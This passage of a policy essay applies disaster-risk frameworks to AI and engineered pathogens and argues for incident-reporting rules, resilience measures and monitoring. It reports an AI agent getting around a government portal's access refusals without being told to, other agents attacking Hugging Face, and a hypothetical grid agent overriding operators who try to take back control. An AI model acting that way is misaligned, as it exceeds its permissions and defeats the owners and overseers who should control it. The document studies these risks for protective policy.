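Any real disagreement is about the second factor, and neither headline number shows it. Cassidy and Mani's practical concern is still sound, because a government that reads "1 in 10,000" may cut its spending on eruptions that could kill millions without threatening the species. For AI, researchers cannot measure either factor, so officials who receive an estimate should first ask whether it refers to an accident, a global catastrophe or extinction.

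### Places, neighbours and owners

Flood planners start with a map, because people on high ground are safe. Exposure to an AI system depends much more on connections than on location. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website, and Australia's distance from San Francisco did not protect it. Geography still matters for control, because AI runs on chips in buildings that need a lot of electricity, and a government can find those buildings.

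A pathogen starts in one place, and health officials may be able to contain the first cluster, but they have little time to do it. In *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues describe how a disease multiplies on its own and spreads through a worldwide network of airports.

The assumption that neighbours can help fails when they all depend on the same technology, and the flood formula does not capture this. Suppose 100 countries run their electricity networks on separate systems, each with a 1% chance a year of a long failure. On average, one country a year loses power, and the other 99 can send engineers and generators. Now suppose all 100 use the same AI system, which also has a 1% chance a year of failing. The average is still one country a year, but now every network fails together about once a century, and nobody can send help. Comparing average losses therefore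 gives an official no reason to prefer separate systems, even though only the shared system could cause a global catastrophe.

COVID-19 was a milder example. According to Sundaram and Mani, governments mostly managed the pandemic alone, with very little coordination. Countries that might have sent masks or doctors abroad needed them at home.

Disaster policy also assumes that the state is responsible for protecting its people. Sundaram and Mani consider it almost impossible to say who would be responsible in a global catastrophe, because none has happened in modern times and smaller disasters are the only guide. The assumption holds fairly well for engineered pathogens, since governments license laboratories and own many of them. With AI, a private company usually has the records of what a system did and the means to switch it off. A disaster office may be legally responsible for protecting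 the public but depend on a foreign company to tell it that something has gone wrong.

### Hazards that get around defences

An embankment works because a river does not search for a way past it, but the agent in the Australian case did something close to searching. It was collecting figures on public spending on medicine when the website refused it some of the information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it then found a way around the blocks, as reported in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Nobody appears to have told it to break in. Security officials are used to human opponents who adapt, but here a system adapted while carrying out an innocent task.

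A partial defence is less useful against a hazard that adapts. Suppose a building has ten unlocked doors and the owner locks nine of them. An intruder who tries one door at random fails 90% of the time, but an intruder who tries every door always gets in, and the nine locks only delay the entry. The delay helps only if a guard is watching. For AI, barriers therefore need monitoring, whereas an embankment protects a town even when nobody is watching it.

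Biological hazards have always adapted to some extent, as when bacteria evolve resistance to drugs. But evolution is unplanned, and doctors usually have time to notice its effects. Before anyone falls ill, a person designing a pathogen could choose one that existing vaccines do not stop.

The Sendai Framework encourages governments to "build back better" after a disaster, in the hope that they will learn from it. Avin and colleagues judge that principle inadequate for threats with "limited reaction time and no second chance". An existential catastrophe is the extreme case, because by most definitions it can happen only once.

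Yet most technological accidents are small, and governments can learn from them as they do from floods. Avin and colleagues draw a lesson from the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. The same Japanese authorities both promoted and supervised nuclear power, so they had too little reason to look for problems. Governments could repeat this mistake by asking their technology ministries to oversee AI, but they can correct it before an AI catastrophe happens.

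People can also draw the wrong lesson from small accidents. A utility might watch an AI system make harmless mistakes for five years, conclude that it fails safely, and then install a more capable version that fails in a new way. One flood in a town is much like the next, but a new AI model may differ from the last one in ways that even its developers have not discovered.

### Four years between reviews

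The next UN hazard list may appear in about 2029, four years after the 2025 edition, but a profile of software hazards can become outdated within a year. Less than a year after the 2025 edition came out, Mozilla was using advanced AI to fix at least 14 times as many Firefox security bugs in a month as in 2025. This figure comes from one company and partly reflects how hard its engineers worked, so it does not measure AI progress in general.

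A capability that doubled every year would grow 16-fold in the four years between editions, and one that doubled every six months would grow 256-fold. A fixed text would become outdated at either rate, so the exact rate is less important. Evidence that AI is safe, such as the mid-2025 trial with laboratory novices, becomes outdated as quickly as evidence of danger.

UNDRR and the International Science Council could mark a few hazard profiles as fast-changing, such as those on malware and biological agents, and ask a small group to check them annually. This would take much less work than revising the whole list every year, which hazards like earthquakes do not require. Annual checks would not help during an accident that unfolds over hours, when officials need a warning from whoever runs the system.

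### From hazards to weak points

Researchers on existential risk have been moving towards methods that disaster officials would recognise. Sundaram and Mani describe a history by Beard and Torres that divides the field into three overlapping waves. The first was made up of worried scientists, such as the physicists who helped create the atomic bomb. They tended to start with one event, such as a nuclear war, and trace its consequences. In the second wave, philosophers such as Nick Bostrom defined risks by their effect on humanity's future. In the third, researchers from many disciplines look for the weaknesses that let a shock spread through a connected world.

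Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a reprint of a 2018 paper, brought the vocabulary of disaster studies into the field. They write existential risk as a product:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

They mean by exposure the points at which a hazard meets a weakness, which is broader than the UN's "people and assets". An existential hazard is one so powerful that the other two factors hardly matter, such as a physics experiment that made the Earth uninhabitable. An existential vulnerability is a weakness through which even a modest shock could lead to the same end. Liu and colleagues sort these weaknesses into four types:

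- **Ontological** vulnerabilities come with being alive, such as our need for food, water and air.
- **Passive** vulnerabilities result from things nobody has done, such as creating an effective global body to manage crises.
- **Active** vulnerabilities result from careless choices, such as putting chips with the same security flaws into computers everywhere.
- **Intentional** vulnerabilities exist because someone wants them. An intelligence service may keep a software flaw secret so that it can use it against a rival, which leaves its own country's infrastructure open to the same attack.

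Laws can do little about the first type of weakness. In principle, they can do a great deal about the last type, intentional weaknesses, but these may be the hardest to remove in practice because a powerful institution benefits from each of them.

Liu and colleagues use AI as an example of what a narrow focus on hazards can miss. An AI far more intelligent than people might be enough to end humanity, but much simpler systems could contribute to the same outcome. AI surveillance could lower one existential risk by helping police stop someone who was engineering a pandemic, but raise others by helping a dictatorship find its opponents. It could also reveal where a country hides its nuclear weapons, which might tempt a rival to strike first. Liu and colleagues also worry that a simple technical fix may give politicians an excuse to ignore everything else.

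The emphasis on vulnerability in UN disaster-risk frameworks suits floods and volcanoes, because nobody can stop rain or an eruption. With technology, people decide whether to create the hazard. A company that doesn't build a dangerous model removes the hazard, at least until a competitor builds one. The case for working on the hazard itself is therefore stronger for AI and biotechnology than for anything disaster offices usually handle.

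Sundaram and Mani also describe a 2025 framework by Constantin Arnscheidt and colleagues, which traces how the world's economic, political and technical systems contribute to catastrophe. It has four elements. Hazards can come from outside these systems, like an asteroid, or from within them, like a weapon. Vulnerabilities determine how badly a hazard hurts us, and amplification turns a small harm into a large one. The fourth element, latent risk, is a danger that people create now but becomes active only in certain future conditions.

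Latent risk is the most useful addition for AI. Suppose a water company automates its pumps and, over ten years, lets the staff who can run them by hand retire. Nothing goes wrong, costs fall, and the annual accident figures improve, but the company has created a risk that will appear when the automatic system fails.

The framework is less helpful for deciding who should act. If risk emerges from the global system, every government and company can say the others are responsible. A regulator would still have to tell a particular water company to keep some trained staff.

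### One AI failure in three parts

Avin and colleagues offer the most practical of these tools. They divide any global catastrophe into a critical system that breaks down, a mechanism that spreads the breakdown worldwide, and a failure to prevent or limit both. They call a system critical if its serious disruption could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its present form. In their example, a large asteroid hits because we lack the means to deflect it, dust from the impact spreads around the world, and the loss of sunlight undermines the food supply.

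The same questions apply to an AI failure. Suppose electricity companies in 40 countries let the same AI agent balance supply and demand. After a routine update, the agent starts disconnecting equipment and overrides operators who try to take back control.

Electricity is the critical system because water, hospitals, payments and food distribution all depend on it. Avin and colleagues note that a long disruption to such services could also set off social unrest that does more harm than the disruption itself.

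The failure spreads through the update, which reaches all 40 countries within hours. If each company tested the update for a week before installing it, or if the companies used different systems, the blackout would be regional and neighbouring countries could help, as they do after a storm.

Prevention can fail at three levels. An engineer mistakes the first warning for an ordinary fault. The developer sees a pattern in its records but waits for its lawyers before telling customers. Internationally, nobody has the job of alerting the other 39 countries or the authority to order a shutdown.

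Even then, a global catastrophe is unlikely. Engineers usually restore power within hours or days, and 800 million people would die only if much of the world went without it for months. That might happen if the agent had physically damaged equipment that takes a year to replace, or if too few people still knew how to run the networks by hand. Spare parts and trained operators could therefore keep a costly week-long outage from becoming a catastrophe, and a government can pay for both without predicting how the AI will fail.

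The same precautions would help after a solar storm or a cyberattack. Avin and colleagues give the similar example of producing food without sunlight, which would help after an asteroid impact, a huge eruption or a nuclear war. It may therefore deserve more attention than a study of any one of these disasters would suggest. They add that a measure's priority also depends on its cost and effectiveness.

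The three parts show which agencies need to cooperate on pandemics. A disease that emerges because a country neglected its animal-health checks may attack the same organs and spread on the same flights as one that escapes from a laboratory. Hospitals can prepare for both with one plan, but it takes vets to prevent the first and laboratory inspectors to prevent the second.

### Eighty-four days without a warning

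In the electricity example, the 39 other countries depended on a developer to warn them. The Australian case shows how slow such a warning can be. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agent gained access to non-public files on a portal that researchers use for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that it took until 10 September, 84 days later, "before there was any notification at all".

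The damage was small. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records and that the agent had reached aggregate statistics and internal file names. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". The government has since asked for the data to be moved from the ageing portal to a better-protected site.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used official documents to reconstruct the delay in detecting and reporting the breach. OpenAI had logged the incident by 12 August, 55 days after it happened, and emailed the Australian government 29 days later. Officials saw the email on 11 September, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI found the incident only because it reviewed its agents' behaviour after some of them attacked Hugging Face in July. The government's systems had not detected it.

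A rule like the one for disease outbreaks, which sets a 24-hour reporting deadline after assessment, would have brought the warning forward by 28 days, to about 13 August, but would not have shortened the first 55 days. It could even reward a company for not looking, since the clock would start only when somebody found the problem. A useful rule would therefore also require developers to check, within a fixed time, what their agents have done on other people's systems. With a week for checking and a day for reporting, Australia would have heard by 26 June.

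That date is before the attack on Hugging Face. Earlier discovery might not have prevented the attack, but OpenAI would have known that one of its agents had already got around another organisation's defences. The strongest reason for reporting minor incidents is that they may reveal a problem before it becomes serious.

The trigger for the duty matters as much as the deadline. Data-breach laws typically apply when personal information is exposed, and they usually place the duty on the organisation that held it. Neither feature suits this case, because the files were not sensitive and the portal's owner did not know about the intrusion. A rule triggered by deaths or financial losses would have missed it too. A better trigger would be behaviour, such as an agent bypassing an explicit refusal on a system its operator does not own.

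Each government would also need a contact point staffed day and night, and an agreed route from there to ministers. In this case the government was responsible for about a tenth of the time between the incident and the prime minister's office learning of it. A contact point could also decide whether to warn other countries. OpenAI's home government would be an obvious second recipient, since it has the most power over the company.

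Companies could reasonably object that agents visit huge numbers of websites and are routinely refused access. If companies had to report every odd action, officials would receive so many trivial notices that they would overlook the serious ones. Marles confirmed that the agents' visits to three other Australian websites appeared "entirely normal", so somebody has to separate ordinary browsing from intrusion. Developers could report only actual bypasses, and an independent auditor could check a sample of what they left out. Keeping minor incidents confidential would also make companies more willing to report them.

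Australia could impose such a rule on companies that offer AI services there, and it plans an AI safety law for 2027. A national law would do little for a poorer country whose market OpenAI could leave with little financial loss. An international agreement could protect victims there too, if each government required developers in its territory to accept the same duty to victims in any country.

### Objections to starting from the worst case

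Many disaster specialists would say that poverty, weak institutions and fragile infrastructure kill far more people than any unusual hazard, and that reducing them helps whichever hazard occurs. A country with good hospitals, food reserves and honest officials would cope better with almost every danger discussed here.

However, general resilience is not enough for hazards that adapt or multiply. Strong institutions would not stop a pathogen designed to defeat existing vaccines, and a wealthy country with advanced infrastructure may depend more on AI than a poor one does. Focusing on vulnerability also tends to leave the work of reducing risk to the potential victims. When a few companies create the hazard, it is fairer and probably cheaper to ask them to take precautions first.

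The field's narrow origins, mainly in the United States and Britain, are another reason for caution. Its literature is also small. Sundaram and Mani searched one large database and found 455 documents using the term "existential risk" and 131 using "global catastrophic risk". Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) observe in *The state of global catastrophic risk research* that the field has grown considerably over two decades but few people have studied the field itself.

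Local values can affect what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom included ageing among global catastrophic risks, a choice that Sundaram and Mani link to transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome their present biological limits. A health minister in a country where people often die before old age might find this choice strange.

The fact that a British philosopher made an argument does not make it wrong. The evidence is also becoming less dependent on philosophers, because the incidents of 2026 left records that investigators in any country could examine. The field's narrow origins probably harm its choice of questions more than its answers. For example, researchers in Lagos or Dhaka might study how an AI failure abroad would affect food imports, which a laboratory in California has little reason to investigate. Sundaram and Mani mention Riesgos Catastróficos Globales,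 a think tank focused on Latin American perspectives, as one attempt to widen the field.

Another objection is that worst cases distract from harm that is already happening. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh quote a 2018 paper by Aicardi and colleagues, who called speculation about general AI "somewhat premature" and wanted more attention to the social and ethical problems of specialised systems. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept that focusing too much on some risks can blind researchers to others, but reply that attention to different risks "needn't be a zero-sum game" and that work on present technologies may help avoid later dangers.

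The reply is convincing for a research field, which can add new projects without closing old ones. It is less convincing for a disaster office with ten employees and a flood season every year, where time spent on an AI scenario is taken from evacuation planning. The word "premature" is also harder to defend now that AI agents have broken into a company and a government website without being instructed to.

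A small office could start with measures that would be worth the money even if no catastrophe came. Operators trained to run a power network by hand are useful in any long blackout. Reports about misbehaving agents would help officials protect a statistics portal this year, and a series of increasingly serious reports would be a reason to spend more. Measures that help only in the worst case, such as producing food without sunlight, are harder for a small office to justify and make more sense as a shared international expense.
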